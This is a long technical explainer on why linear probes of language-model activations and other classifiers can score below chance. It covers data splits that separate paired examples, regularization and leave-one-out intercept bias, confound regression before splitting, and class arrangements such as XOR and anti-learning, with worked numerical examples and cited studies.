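Splitting a dataset can push a probe below chance even without deliberate balancing if the two classes are hard to tell apart. *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* includes a drawing of the case in which one of eight test examples was classified correctly. Each example in Etzel's drawing is a single number. Twelve blue examples come from a bell curve centered on −0.1 and twelve red ones from a bell curve centered on 0.1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each of three cross-validation folds holds out four examples of each color.

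In the fold that Etzel describes, the held-out blue examples have a higher average than the held-out red ones, although blue has the lower average in the full dataset. Removing these examples leaves a training set in which the blue average is even further below the red one. The classifier puts its cut-off between the two training averages and labels low values blue, so it mislabels all four held-out blue examples and three of the four red ones.

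The three differences between red and blue averages are tied together:

training gap = 1.5 × full gap − 0.5 × test gap

If the full gap is zero, the training and test gaps always have opposite signs. If the full gap is positive, they do so when the test gap is negative or more than three times the full gap. About 60% of random test sets of this size meet one of those conditions when the full gap is 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 4% do when it is one standard deviation. Below-chance scores are therefore much more common when the signal is weak.

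### Pairs with opposite labels

The smallest groups, contrast pairs, do the most damage. The two examples in a pair share nearly all their content but have opposite labels, like a statement and its negation. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has memorized the shared content gives the test example its partner's label, which is always wrong. In an 80/20 split of individual rows, about 80% of the test examples have their partner in the training set. A probe that copied the partner's label for those examples and guessed at random on the rest would score about 10%.

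A classifier can score below chance on test examples that also appear in the training set with different labels. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of standard time-series collections, separated the test series that also appear in the training set from those that don't. Repeats usually raise accuracy because the training set already contains the answer. In the Strawberry dataset, however, some repeated series have conflicting labels, and the classifier got 0% of the repeated series right and 98.6% of the rest.

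Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects a published finding based on such a score. Each example in the data is a pair of replies to the same conversation, one of which a person preferred. The first version of the paper reported 21.75% accuracy for a probe trained to label single replies as preferred or rejected, and 84.5% for a second probe trained on the difference between the two replies' activations. It concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies and not as a property of each one.

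Both figures came from splitting the dataset by row instead of by pair. For the single-reply probe, 74% of the test replies had their partner in training. If the probe classified about half of the other 26% correctly, it was right on only about 12% of the replies whose partners were in training. When Kirin kept pairs together, accuracy rose to 54.9%, which is weak but above chance.

The second probe's score was instead too high. Its dataset contained two rows for each pair: the difference between the replies, and the same difference with its sign reversed. Reversing the sign of the input also reverses the score of a linear probe without an intercept, so a probe that has fitted one row automatically gets the other right. With both rows of each pair kept on the same side of the train-test split and an unrelated truncation error fixed, this probe scored 61.5%. The single-reply probe scored 60.8%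 when Kirin used it to rank the same pairs. The difference was not significant, so the results no longer gave evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found the same problem in a probe meant to detect conflicts between a text and what a model remembers. Each training example has one version in which the text contradicts the usual answer and one in which it doesn't. A random split by row gave 24.4% accuracy at layer 8. Keeping both versions of each example on the same side of the split raised this to 56%, while the best layer reached about 88%. The 24.4% came from the way Yen had split the data, though it could have been mistaken for a finding about early layers.

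Such a split also distorts comparisons between layers. A layer with little usable signal is more likely to fall below chance, because the probe has little to learn from except shared content. Plotting accuracy by layer therefore exaggerates the difference between weak and strong layers. Yen concludes that researchers should not use accuracy from a leaky split to choose a layer.

Separated pairs may also have contributed to Marks's result. Unless the two datasets happened to be split the same way, most test statements had their opposite in training. Garg's text classifiers show how much memorizing a city and country can affect accuracy. Garg trained a decision-tree method on the original city statements and tested it on the negated ones, which contain the same pairs of places with the labels reversed. It scored 35% (95% interval 32–37%). A linear text classifier memorized less and scored 47%.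 Because Garg trained on one complete dataset and tested on the other, the 35% shows the effect of reused pairs without the chance effects of a random split.

### How to split, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to assign each statement and its negation to the same side of the split, then check that no pair crosses it. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Kirin similarly keeps all answers to a question on the same side and checks this in code. Grouping leaves fewer independent test units, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole pairs or questions.

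Discarding the negations would avoid separated pairs, but it could make the probe worse. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that training on statements and their opposites improves generalization, especially to other negated statements.

Keeping pairs together doesn't solve the India problem, because different pairs can name the same country. The researcher can instead put every statement about a country on the same side of the split, so that the probe can't use anything it learned about the word "India" on the test set. But the test then measures whether the probe works on countries that weren't in its training data, which is usually harder and may not be what the researcher wanted to know.

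In other datasets, splitting by group lowers scores. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested probes on questions about scientists, with several questions about each person. One probe scored 0.867 when questions about the same person could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.681 when they couldn't. Related examples on both sides inflate the score if they tend to share a label, and lower it if they tend to have opposite labels or if each group is balanced. A researcher who splits by group only after seeing a low score will miss inflated scores.

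Groups can also overlap. The false statement "The city of Chicago is in Madagascar" belongs with other statements about Chicago and with those about Madagascar. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) merges any groups that share a member and assigns each merged group to one side of the split. This could fail with city statements, because every false statement links the city's real country to the wrong one, and a few hundred such links could join nearly all the countries into one group. The same paper creates its negative examples only after the split, which suggests a solution. A researcher could first divide the countries between training and testing, then pick each wrong country from the same side as the city, though this leaves fewer wrong countries to choose from.

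The split also needs to stay consistent as the dataset grows. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each group to a set by a fixed function of its name. A random shuffle, even with a fixed seed, moves examples between sets without warning when new data is added. In the paper's collection of homepages, balancing topics between classes removed topic as a cue but didn't stop related snapshots from appearing on both sides of the split, so a proper split is still necessary.

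Another option is to balance a cue within both the training and test sets, as Görgen and colleagues did by holding out one run in each order. This gives exactly 50% accuracy in the four-run example, but the classifier trains on two runs instead of three. It also works only for cues that the researcher has identified. Matching the shares of true and false statements in the two sets balances the classes overall, but the statements about any one country can still be mostly true in training and mostly false in testing, or the reverse.

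Drawing the training and test sets independently removes the negative relation between them for every cue, including unknown ones. The best way to do this is to write or collect new test examples, which takes time and money. Sampling both sets with replacement from the existing dataset is free, but the same statement can then appear in both. If a researcher draws 500 training statements from 1,500 this way, about 28% of the test draws will also be in the training set. A probe that has memorized those and guesses on the rest would score about 64% on pure noise. Sampling with replacement is therefore useful for checking whether split dependence caused a low score, but not for measuring how well a probe works.

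Larger datasets help only if the groups within them grow. If new countries are added with ten statements each, a probe that follows country names still has an expected accuracy of 28%. Each country would need about 6,400 statements to bring that accuracy within one point of chance.

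## How do regularization and preprocessing push scores below chance?

A probe can score below chance without learning any pattern from the activations. If a strong penalty shrinks its weights to almost zero, its output depends almost entirely on the intercept, which reflects the class balance of the training set. Holding out a true statement leaves a slightly higher share of false ones in that set, which shifts the intercept toward "false". On data with no signal, this shift can produce an AUROC of 0. Preprocessing can also push scores below chance if the researcher does it before splitting the data.

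### What a strong penalty leaves behind

At the minimum of logistic regression's penalized loss, the slope with respect to every parameter is zero. For the unpenalized intercept, this means that the average predicted probability in training equals π, the share of true statements in the training set. For the weights, it means that

w = (1/(2αN)) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that it is true. As the penalty strength α grows, the weights shrink toward zero and every prediction approaches π. The score approaches log(π/(1 − π)), the log-odds of the training classes. Replacing pᵢ with π in the formula gives

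w ≈ π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)/(2α)

So the weights of a heavily penalized logistic probe point in the same direction as those of a difference-of-means probe, but are very small.

Small weights don't affect the ranking if one probe scores all the test examples, because every score includes the same intercept. They become a problem when the researcher pools scores from several probes with different intercepts. Leave-one-out cross-validation requires pooling because AUROC compares true statements with false ones, and each fold contains only one statement.

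### How leave-one-out reaches an AUROC of 0

A researcher might test a probe on 10 true and 10 false statements, holding out one at a time, with a penalty so strong that the weights are practically zero. When the researcher holds out a true statement, the training set has 9 true and 10 false ones. The held-out statement scores log(9/10) ≈ −0.105, a probability of 47%, so the probe classifies it as false. When the researcher holds out a false statement, it scores log(10/9) ≈ 0.105, so the probe classifies it as true. All 20 predictions are wrong, and every true statement ranks below every false one, so the pooled accuracy and AUROC are both 0.

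Here the split dependence involves only the labels. The two possible intercepts are only 0.21 apart, so the effect is strong only if the rest of the score, w·x, varies little between statements. The table shows the expected AUROC if w·x follows a bell curve and has no relation to the label.

| Standard deviation of w·x | AUROC with 10 true and 10 false | AUROC with 100 true and 100 false |
|---|---|---|
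| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Under a strong penalty, multiplying α by ten divides the spread of w·x by ten. A dataset ten times larger therefore does little to prevent below-chance scores if the penalty is also ten times stronger.

The size of the effect also depends on the metric. With 30 true and 70 false statements, the two intercepts are log(29/70) ≈ −0.88 and log(30/69) ≈ −0.83. Both are negative, so the probe labels every statement false and gets an unremarkable 70% right, but its AUROC is still 0. In work on gene-expression data, Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found that the bias in the error rate is severe only in quite restricted situations, while the bias in AUROC can be much larger and more frequent.

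Measures that use the predicted probabilities are less sensitive than accuracy. In the example with 20 statements, accuracy is 0% instead of 50%, but the average log loss, −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), is 0.747, only slightly worse than the 0.693 of a probe that always answers 50%. One respondent in *Recent paper*, a discussion on the user forum of the statistics software Stan, made the same point and added that two models evaluated on the same data are likely to have similar biases, so the difference between their log scores is more trustworthy than either score. In the respondent's experience, the uncertainty in such a comparison is much larger than any remaining bias.

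Changing how the intercept is treated does not reliably prevent below-chance scores. Some software penalizes the intercept along with the weights, which pulls it toward zero. But if all the activations share a large average vector, w·x can supply the same constant offset. Holding out a true statement from a balanced dataset leaves one more false statement than true ones, so the weights tilt away from the shared vector. This lowers the held-out statement's score because its activation also contains that vector.

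A difference-of-means probe can also score below chance in leave-one-out testing, even though it has no penalty and its midway cut-off ignores the class counts. With 10 examples per class, holding one out leaves its class with 9. The average of those 9 is noisier than the other class's average, and when there are many dimensions, the noise tends to put it farther from the held-out example. The probe therefore favors the other class, which is always wrong. If the activations were pure noise in 3,584 independent dimensions, its accuracy would be about 24%. With 50 dimensions it would be about 47%, which is probably closer to the result for real activations, since these tend to vary mostly along a limited number of directions.

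### How large is the effect in practice?

Austin and colleagues (preprint 2024, *Science Advances* 2025) call this negative relation between training and test labels "distributional bias". To show how much information the training labels carry about the test labels, they built a predictor that ignores the features and outputs the negative of the average training label. In leave-one-out cross-validation, it gets an AUROC of 1 on any dataset, while a predictor that outputs the average itself gets 0.

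Ordinary classifiers resemble the second predictor because their predictions tend toward the training average. Austin and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on random labels and 20 random features, usually with 250 examples and with 10% to 90% positives. Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbor method, whose predictions stay less close to the average, both averaged 0.48. When they varied the penalty strength for logistic regression, the AUROC was 0 at all the high strengths and averaged 0.48 at the lowest.

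Holding out more examples weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With 100 examples held out from datasets of 250 to 300, the trick predictor still averaged 0.55. Stratification, which gives each fold the same class balance, works only if each class divides evenly among the folds. With five examples per fold and 20% positives, each fold can hold exactly one positive, and logistic regression had the expected AUROC of 0.50. With 50% positives, each fold would need 2.5 positives, and the AUROC was below 0.45.

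On real data, this bias lowers scores more when the signal is weak. Austin and colleagues reduced 49 public datasets to 50 examples each and compared ordinary leave-one-out with a corrected version. The correction raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. Scores on easy datasets barely changed, but several hard datasets scored as low as 0 with the ordinary method, while none fell below 0.4 with the correction. In four published medical analyses, the correction raised AUROC by between 0.005 and 0.021. The bias is therefore unlikely to lower a strong probe's score by much. It matters most for small datasets and layers with weak signal, where below-chance scores tend to occur.

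The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong penalty. One of the medical analyses predicted side effects of cancer immunotherapy from measurements of immune cells. With ordinary leave-one-out, penalty strengths between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² scored highest, with a best AUROC of 0.817. With the corrected version, strengths between 10² and 10⁵ scored highest, with a best AUROC of 0.845. Ordinary leave-one-out had given some of these strongly penalized models an AUROC of 0, even though they predicted well. Even when the penalty was chosen by a separate cross-validation within each training set, the final score on random data stayed below chance as long as the outer loop used ordinary leave-one-out.

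Rebalanced leave-one-out corrects this by removing one more example from each training set, chosen at random from the class opposite to the held-out example's. In the example with 20 statements, every probe then trains on 9 true and 9 false statements, every intercept is about 0, and the pooled AUROC returns to about 0.5 on random data. A version for larger folds removes only enough extra examples to balance the classes. With 50 true and 50 false statements and five held out at a time, each probe trains on 47 of each.

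Adjusting the scores afterwards is riskier. Austin and colleagues tried standardizing each held-out prediction against the same model's predictions on its training data. This worked for logistic regression, but it inflated the AUROC of a method that copies the label of the nearest training example, sometimes to above 0.8 on random data. That method outputs only 0 or 1, so many predictions are tied. The adjustment breaks the ties according to the training average, which reveals the held-out label.

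### What a weak penalty lets in

With a very weak penalty, the weights cause the problem and the intercept hardly matters. Once a probe separates the training classes perfectly, larger weights keep lowering the loss, so without a penalty they would grow without limit. Much of what such a probe fits is chance correlation. With 100 statements and 3,584 dimensions of independent noise, about 165 dimensions will correlate with the label more strongly than 0.2 in either direction.

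When a small balanced dataset is split into training and test sets, accidental patterns in the training set tend to reverse in the test set, as they did with the country names. A weak penalty lets the probe fit these patterns closely, including the content of individual statement pairs. A stronger penalty often helps, but some arrangements of the classes, covered in the next section, make a probe fail at any penalty strength.

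The penalty also affects which cue the probe uses. Suppose two activation dimensions both predict the label perfectly in training. Dimension A is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while dimension B is +10 and −10. The probe can reach the same score with either, but B needs only a tenth of the weight, so using B incurs a smaller penalty. The penalty for a given score is smallest when B has ten times the weight of A. Because B's values are also ten times larger, it contributes 100 times as much to the score, or 99% of the total.

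If B reverses in the test data and A doesn't, this probe gets every statement wrong. If the researcher had first rescaled both dimensions to the same standard deviation, A and B would have contributed equally and canceled out, leaving every statement at the cut-off. We can't tell from either result which dimension the language model uses. The probe relied more on B because of the units, and a difference-of-means probe would do the same.

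When the cues differ in accuracy, the strength of the penalty can determine which one the probe uses. Suppose that A still matches the label every time, while B takes the values +3 and −3 and matches it 90% of the time. Under a strong penalty, the weights are proportional to the difference of means, so A contributes 1 unit to the score and B contributes 0.8 × 3² = 7.2. The probe's predictions therefore depend on B and are 90% accurate in training. Under a very weak penalty, the probe is fitted to classify every training example correctly, so it relies on A and ignores B. If B matches the label only 10% of the time in the test data, the strongly penalized probe is 10% accurate and the weakly penalized one is 100% accurate, even though both were trained on the same examples.

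### Removing a confound before the split

Researchers often try to remove an unwanted cue before training. A common method is confound regression, which fits each dimension as a linear function of the cue and keeps only what the cue doesn't predict. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found that this can push a classifier's accuracy significantly below chance.

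Snoek and colleagues predicted sex from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. Men's brains are larger on average, and brain size had a correlation of about 0.6 with sex in these data, so they tested whether a classifier could use anything besides size. Their linear classifier used up to 412,473 measurements of gray matter or 128,340 of white matter, and they scored it by ten-fold cross-validation. Without correction for brain size, it performed well above chance. After they regressed out brain size across the whole dataset, it fell significantly below chance in every white-matter analysis and some of the gray-matter ones. When they instead estimated the regression on the training folds and applied it unchanged to the test fold, the classifier performed significantly above chance in every analysis.

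In the extreme case, where the confound coincides exactly with the label, regressing it out of the whole dataset gives both classes the same average in every dimension. Any difference between the class averages in the training set then requires an opposite difference in the test set. Snoek and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 dimensions of pure noise and got 0% accuracy. The effect is weaker when the confound is less correlated with the label. If the correlation is r, regressing out the confound multiplies the typical size of chance correlations between dimensions and the label by √(1 − r²), which is 0.76 for r = 0.65. The two classes in the full dataset are then more alike than chance would make them, so patterns in the training set are more likely to reverse in the test set.

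Snoek and colleagues used this to predict the bias in 500 randomly generated datasets, each with 100 examples and 200 dimensions. They calculated the correlation between each dimension and the label. The standard deviation of these correlations across dimensions had a correlation of 0.73 with cross-validated accuracy. Accuracy tended to be below 50% when the standard deviation was smaller than the value expected by chance, about 1/√(N − 1) for N independent examples. The same check takes little compute on activations, but it is less precise there because neighboring dimensions may not be independent.

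A permutation test doesn't protect against this error. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with brain size, so the shuffled datasets lack the unnatural balance that lowered the real score. Snoek and colleagues used such a test, and it correctly ruled out luck as the cause of the low scores, which came entirely from the preprocessing.

The bias may also have hidden real effects. Snoek and colleagues point to a 2013 brain-imaging study in which Todd and colleagues tried to decode which rule a person was following. They could no longer decode the rule after regressing out reaction time over the whole dataset. In a later study, Woolgar and colleagues corrected for reaction time in a different way and still found widespread decoding. Regressing out statement length over all the statements would carry the same risk for a truth probe.

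Other corrections can push scores too high. Snoek and colleagues also tried discarding participants until brain size no longer correlated significantly with sex. This sometimes raised performance, even though it removed 46% of the participants from the gray-matter data. In a simulation they chose to show the effect clearly, the classifier got 75% of the discarded examples wrong but only 20% of the retained ones, so the procedure had mostly removed examples that were hard to classify. *Confound-leakage* (2022) reports that confound regression can also inflate results. In its clinical example, treating depression as a confound made a model seem better at predicting attention deficit hyperactivity disorder than it was.

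### Preprocessing that never uses the labels

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that preprocessing the whole dataset is not safe in general, even if the step ignores the labels and anything related to them. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, advises that it is safe when the step selects the features with the highest variance.

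In their main example, they selected the highest-variance features from the full dataset before fitting a linear regression. The cross-validated error was higher than the true error on new data. An extreme value in a test example raises the variance of its feature, which makes that feature more likely to be selected. Test examples therefore have more extreme values in the selected features than new examples would, and are harder to predict.

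Grouping rare categories can instead make cross-validated scores too high. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, 20 training examples and one test example, and the researcher merges every category that appears only once in the whole dataset. The test example counts toward its own category, so one matching training example is enough to keep that category separate, while a new example would need two. Moscovich and Rosset's formula for noise-free data gives a cross-validated error of 0.36 and a true error of 0.72. In their simulations, changing the amount of noise or the size of the test set could reverse the bias.

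These experiments measured errors in predicting quantities, so they don't show that label-free preprocessing can push a probe's AUROC below 0.5. But they give reason for caution, because the bias in the main example grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of samples, and probing usually combines many dimensions with few samples. The practice is also common. Moscovich and Rosset found that seven of 20 *Science* papers that used cross-validation had preprocessed the full dataset before cross-validating.

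The bias is negligible if the preprocessing step would have given the same result without the test examples. For example, in a dataset of superconducting materials whose features had very different scales, the 10 highest-variance features were the same in 995 of 1,000 random samples of 20 materials. Centering is also harmless for many probes. Subtracting the same vector from every activation doesn't change the predictions of a logistic probe with an unpenalized intercept, because the intercept compensates for the shift.

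### Tracing a low score to its source

A quick check is to replace every activation vector with zeros and rerun the analysis. A sound procedure then gives an AUROC of 0.5, because all the scores within a comparison are tied. Pooled leave-one-out on 10 true and 10 false statements gives 0, so the problem is visible even without the real activations.

Another check is to repeat the analysis with penalties from very weak to very strong. If the pooled AUROC falls toward 0 as the penalty grows, the shifting intercepts are the likely cause. If it is low only under weak penalties, the probe may be fitting chance patterns in the sample or the content of separated pairs. A sudden change between two moderate strengths suggests that the probe has switched cues. If so, rescaling the dimensions should change the penalty strength at which the switch happens.

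Computing AUROC separately within each fold and averaging the results removes the effect of differing intercepts, because each comparison is then between two examples scored by the same probe. Each fold needs at least one example of each class. With very little data, the researcher can hold out one true and one false statement at a time and count how often the probe scores the true one higher. If the AUROC is still low, it needs another explanation, such as split dependence in the activations or the removal of a confound from the whole dataset.

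To rule out preprocessing as the cause, the researcher should estimate every step on the training examples alone in each fold, then apply it unchanged to the test examples. This includes scaling, dimension reduction, confound removal and the choice of layer. Moscovich and Rosset note that scikit-learn's pipeline module does this automatically. The module can't undo processing that someone applied before saving the activations, so if the files contain standardized or "cleaned" vectors, the researcher needs to go back to the raw ones.

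## Which arrangements of the classes make a classifier systematically wrong?

A network's activations can carry plenty of information about a property that no linear probe can read. With enough data, a linear probe usually scores at chance on such a property. It is systematically wrong only if the training examples also lead it to predict the wrong labels. This can happen when part of the data is missing from the training set or, in a few unusual datasets, when examples with opposite labels resemble each other more than examples with the same label do.

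### Nested and interleaved classes

Suppose the activations of true statements lie close to a central point, and those of false statements surround it on all sides. Distance from the center separates these classes, but no flat boundary does. If both classes have the same average, then with unlimited data the difference of means is zero and the best logistic regression weights are all zero. Every statement then gets the same score, so AUROC is 0.5. In a small sample, the averages differ by chance, so the probe's direction is arbitrary. But if both classes are symmetric about the center, a random true statement outranks a random false one half the time along any direction, so the expected AUROC on independent test data is still 0.5.

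For its 2026 competition *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, BlueDot trained a small network to predict eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food. At one layer, seven of the features each have their own direction in the activations, but the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, does not. One solver measured an AUROC of 0.487 for this feature with a linear probe and 0.987 with a small neural network that read the same 64 numbers. Texts that mention food lie toward one end of an axis and those that don't lie toward the other, while texts that mention a country lie near the middle.

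The network uses this arrangement. In *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission*, another solver edited the activations. Moving the activations of texts without a country toward the center changed the network's prediction to "country" 82% of the time, and moving those of texts with a country outward changed it to "no country" 99% of the time. The linear probe's failure therefore did not show whether the network had the information.

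This solver's linear probe averaged 44.5% accuracy over ten seeds, which the post calls below chance. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, a third solution, reports 43% and calls it chance. On 300 balanced test texts, 43% would be 2.4 standard deviations below the 50% expected from guessing, and on 1,500 it would be 5.4. The agreement between the solvers is weak further evidence, because they probed the same network, probably on the same texts. If the shortfall is real, split dependence could explain it, because the two classes have nearly the same average.

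The third solver also built a new hidden feature by placing one class on a ring around the other and forcing the ring's average close to zero. The post describes a linear probe's score of 0.32 on this feature as chance. If that score is accuracy on balanced classes, it is far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Forcing the class averages to match across the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets could produce such a score.

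Inseparable classes also occur in language models that weren't designed as puzzles. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read the last digit of the numbers 0 to 999 from the vectors that language models assign to them. Accuracy was about 87% for a transformer, the standard modern design, but close to the 10% expected by chance for an LSTM, an older design. The averages of the ten classes did differ in the LSTM, but the variation within each class was too large for a linear probe to tell the classes apart.

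They also constructed an extreme case in which the numbers lie along a line in their usual order, so the last digits repeatedly run from 0 to 9. A linear classifier can divide this line into at most ten intervals, and any long interval contains all ten digits about equally often. Its accuracy cannot exceed 10.9%, but the arrangement does not systematically lower it below 10%.

### Differences in spread

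A classifier can beat chance accuracy even when both classes have the same average. Suppose one class has the values −1 and 1, and the other has −3 and 3. Both average 0, and the AUROC is 0.5. But a classifier that assigns everything below 2 to the first class gets only the −3 examples wrong, so its accuracy is 75%.

This example contradicts Fu and colleagues' claim, made as part of a theorem, that no linear probe can beat chance if the class averages are equal. The claim does hold for a logistic probe with unlimited data, because its weights are then zero.

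Görgen and colleagues showed how a difference in spread can mislead researchers. In their experiment, 17 people pressed a button with the left index finger 12 times per run and with the right index finger 3 times. The team averaged the brain responses for each hand within each run, then trained a linear classifier on the averages. Averaging doesn't change the expected response, but an average of 3 trials has twice the standard deviation of an average of 12. Within two seconds of the press, the classifier appeared to detect which hand a person had used from large areas of the brain. That is too early for the blood-flow signal that the scanner measures.

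The wider class's training average tends to fall farther from the center the two classes share. A cut-off midway between the two averages therefore usually puts that center, where most of the narrower class lies, on the narrower class's side. If both classes are normally distributed, with equal numbers of examples and one standard deviation twice the other, this happens in about 70% of training sets. When Görgen and colleagues ran the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, it gave a significant group result 33% of the time instead of 5%. Using equal numbers of trials reduced this to 5.4%.

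A difference in spread around a common center therefore tends to raise accuracy, and it leaves AUROC at 0.5 if both classes are symmetric, so it doesn't explain a below-chance score.

### When training shows only one side

Nested classes can produce an inversion if the training set contains only one side of the outer class. Suppose an activation dimension records how far a number in a statement is above or below the correct one. True statements are at 0, false statements with too high a number are at +3, and false statements with too low a number are at −3. The false statements all have numbers that are too high in the training set and too low in the test set.

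A difference-of-means probe puts its cut-off at 1.5 and classifies higher values as false. In the test set, true statements are at 0 and false ones are at −3, so the probe classifies both as true. If the classes are balanced, its accuracy is 50%, which looks like guessing. But the probe scores every false statement as more likely to be true than every true one, so the AUROC is 0.

More generally, if a share q of the false test statements are too high, the AUROC is q and the accuracy is (1 + q)/2. An even mixture gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an accuracy of 75%. The worst possible accuracy for this probe is 50%, which looks like chance, but the AUROC is then 0 because the probe ranks every pair of true and false statements in the wrong order.

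### Classes inside topics

Classes can also be nested within clusters, such as topics or templates, that each contain both true and false statements. A probe trained on some topics can then score false statements above true ones in a new topic, even if truth affects the activations in the same way in every topic.

In this invented example, true statements are exactly 1 higher than false ones in every topic:

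| Topic | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 90, all at 1 | 10, all at 0 |
| B (training) | 10, all at 11 | 90, all at 10 |
| C (held out) | 50, all at 6 | 50, all at 5 |

Most statements in topic A are true and most in topic B are false, so the average over both training topics is 2 for true statements and 9 for false ones. A difference-of-means probe therefore classifies low values as true, with a cut-off of 5.5. It gets every statement in topic C wrong, so its accuracy there is 0% and its AUROC is 0.

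A random split of topics A and B would hide the problem. The probe would score about 90%, with an AUROC of about 0.81, because the topic alone predicts most labels. Splitting by topic reveals that the probe has learned the topics. If each training topic had equal numbers of true and false statements, the averages would be 6 and 5, and the probe would rank topic C correctly.

### XOR with a missing corner

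The truth of a simple statement depends on whether the fact in it is right and whether the statement negates it. This is an XOR-like rule, because a wrong fact makes a statement false, and so does a negation, but the two together make it true. Suppose the activations contain only these two features, and each one adds a fixed vector. Any linear score s then satisfies

s(right, plain) + s(wrong, negated) = s(right, negated) + s(wrong, plain)

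Suppose a researcher trains a probe on three of the four kinds of statement:

- "Chicago is in the United States" (true), which scores +1
- "Chicago is not in the United States" (false), which scores −1
- "Chicago is in Madagascar" (false), which scores −1

The score of "Chicago is not in Madagascar" must then be −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. The probe classifies this true statement as false, and more strongly than it classifies any training statement. The same is true of every linear classifier that gets the other three kinds right. If the test set contains only this kind of statement, accuracy will show the failure, but AUROC can't be computed because it needs both classes.

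If all four kinds appear in equal numbers in both training and testing, a linear probe can do no better than about chance unless the model also has a separate direction for the combination of the two features. The next section covers that case.

*Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets* (Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin, 2020) extended the example to eight yes-or-no variables combined by repeated XOR, which gives 256 cases. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each variable separately, scored 0% in leave-one-out cross-validation and never exceeded 50% with any number of folds. A small neural network scored above 90% with few folds but well below 50% with many.

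These datasets include every possible case, so the 0% is another result that depends on how the data are split. Roadknight and colleagues recommend leave-one-out as the safest validation method, but Austin and colleagues' results on shifting intercepts suggest the opposite for small datasets with weak signals.

### Anti-learning and the win-loss game

Most classifiers rely on similar examples having the same label. The blog post *Antilearning* suggests that competition could give similar examples opposite labels. For example, if the chipmaker Intel misses its earnings forecast, its rival AMD may be doing well. A reader objected that market conditions probably move both companies in the same direction, which could outweigh the effect of competition.

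Kowalczyk and Chapelle (2005), in *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, studied datasets on which most algorithms do well in training but systematically worse than guessing on new examples. They call this anti-learning and describe it as a property of the dataset, distinct from overfitting. A classifier that has fitted pure noise scores about 50% on new, independent data, whereas in anti-learning the errors are so consistent that reversing the classifier gives good predictions.

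Kowalczyk (2007), in *Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data*, constructs such datasets from a game. In each round, one player has a big win or a big loss, and the other players share the opposite change equally. Some players can only win big and others can only lose big. The classifier has to tell whether a round had a big winner or a big loser. Here is a version with four players:

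| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 wins | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Win |
| Player 2 wins | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | Win |
| Player 3 loses | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | Loss |
| Player 4 loses | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | Loss |

The dot product measures how similar two rounds are by multiplying their results player by player and adding up the products. It is −4 between the two wins and between the two losses, but +4 between any win and any loss, so rounds with opposite labels are more alike than rounds with the same label.

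Suppose we train a difference-of-means probe on the first and third rounds. Its weights are (2, −2, 2, −2) and its intercept is 0, so player 1's win scores 8 and player 3's loss scores −8, both correct. But player 2's win scores −8 and player 4's loss scores 8, so the probe gets both new rounds wrong and its AUROC on them is 0. The four rounds are the corners of a square with matching labels at opposite corners, as in XOR.

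With K players and a big win or loss of size μ, the dot product is

- −μ²K/(K − 1)² for two rounds with the same label but different deciding players
- +μ²K/(K − 1)² for two rounds with opposite labels

In Kowalczyk's datasets, the classifier receives only measurements that mix the players' results. In the simplest version, the mixing multiplies every dot product by the same constant, so examples with opposite labels remain more alike than examples with the same label.

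### Why new examples land on the wrong side

Kowalczyk's theorem covers classifiers whose score has the form

f(x) = Σ yᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

where yᵢ is the label of training example i (+1 or −1), k measures similarity, αᵢ is a weight that is never negative, and Σ yᵢαᵢ = 0, so both classes have the same total weight. For a linear classifier, k is the dot product. Difference-of-means probes have this form, and so do support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Logistic probes with an unpenalized intercept also qualify, because each training activation enters their weights with the sign of its label, and the multipliers add up to zero.

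The theorem assumes that there is some number b₀ that separates the two kinds of similarity. For rounds with different deciding players, k must be below b₀ if the labels match and above b₀ if they don't. Now take a new round x with label y, whose deciding player never appeared in training. Replacing every similarity with b₀ gives

y Σ yᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) < b₀ · y Σ yᵢ αᵢ = 0

Each training example pushes the score of x toward its own label, in proportion to its weight and its similarity to x. The two classes have equal total weight, but all the examples of the wrong class are more similar to x, so the sum of these contributions has the wrong sign. Every new win therefore scores lower than every new loss, and changing the intercept can't fix the order.

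The classifier can still get a round right if the deciding player appeared in training, so the theorem limits the overall AUROC to at most n · P/π, where n is the number of training examples, P is the probability of the most common deciding player, and π is the share of the rarer class. With 200 equally likely players and balanced classes, the limit is n/100. The AUROC is therefore at most 0.10 with ten training examples, but the limit reaches 1 at 100 examples and no longer restricts the AUROC from there on.

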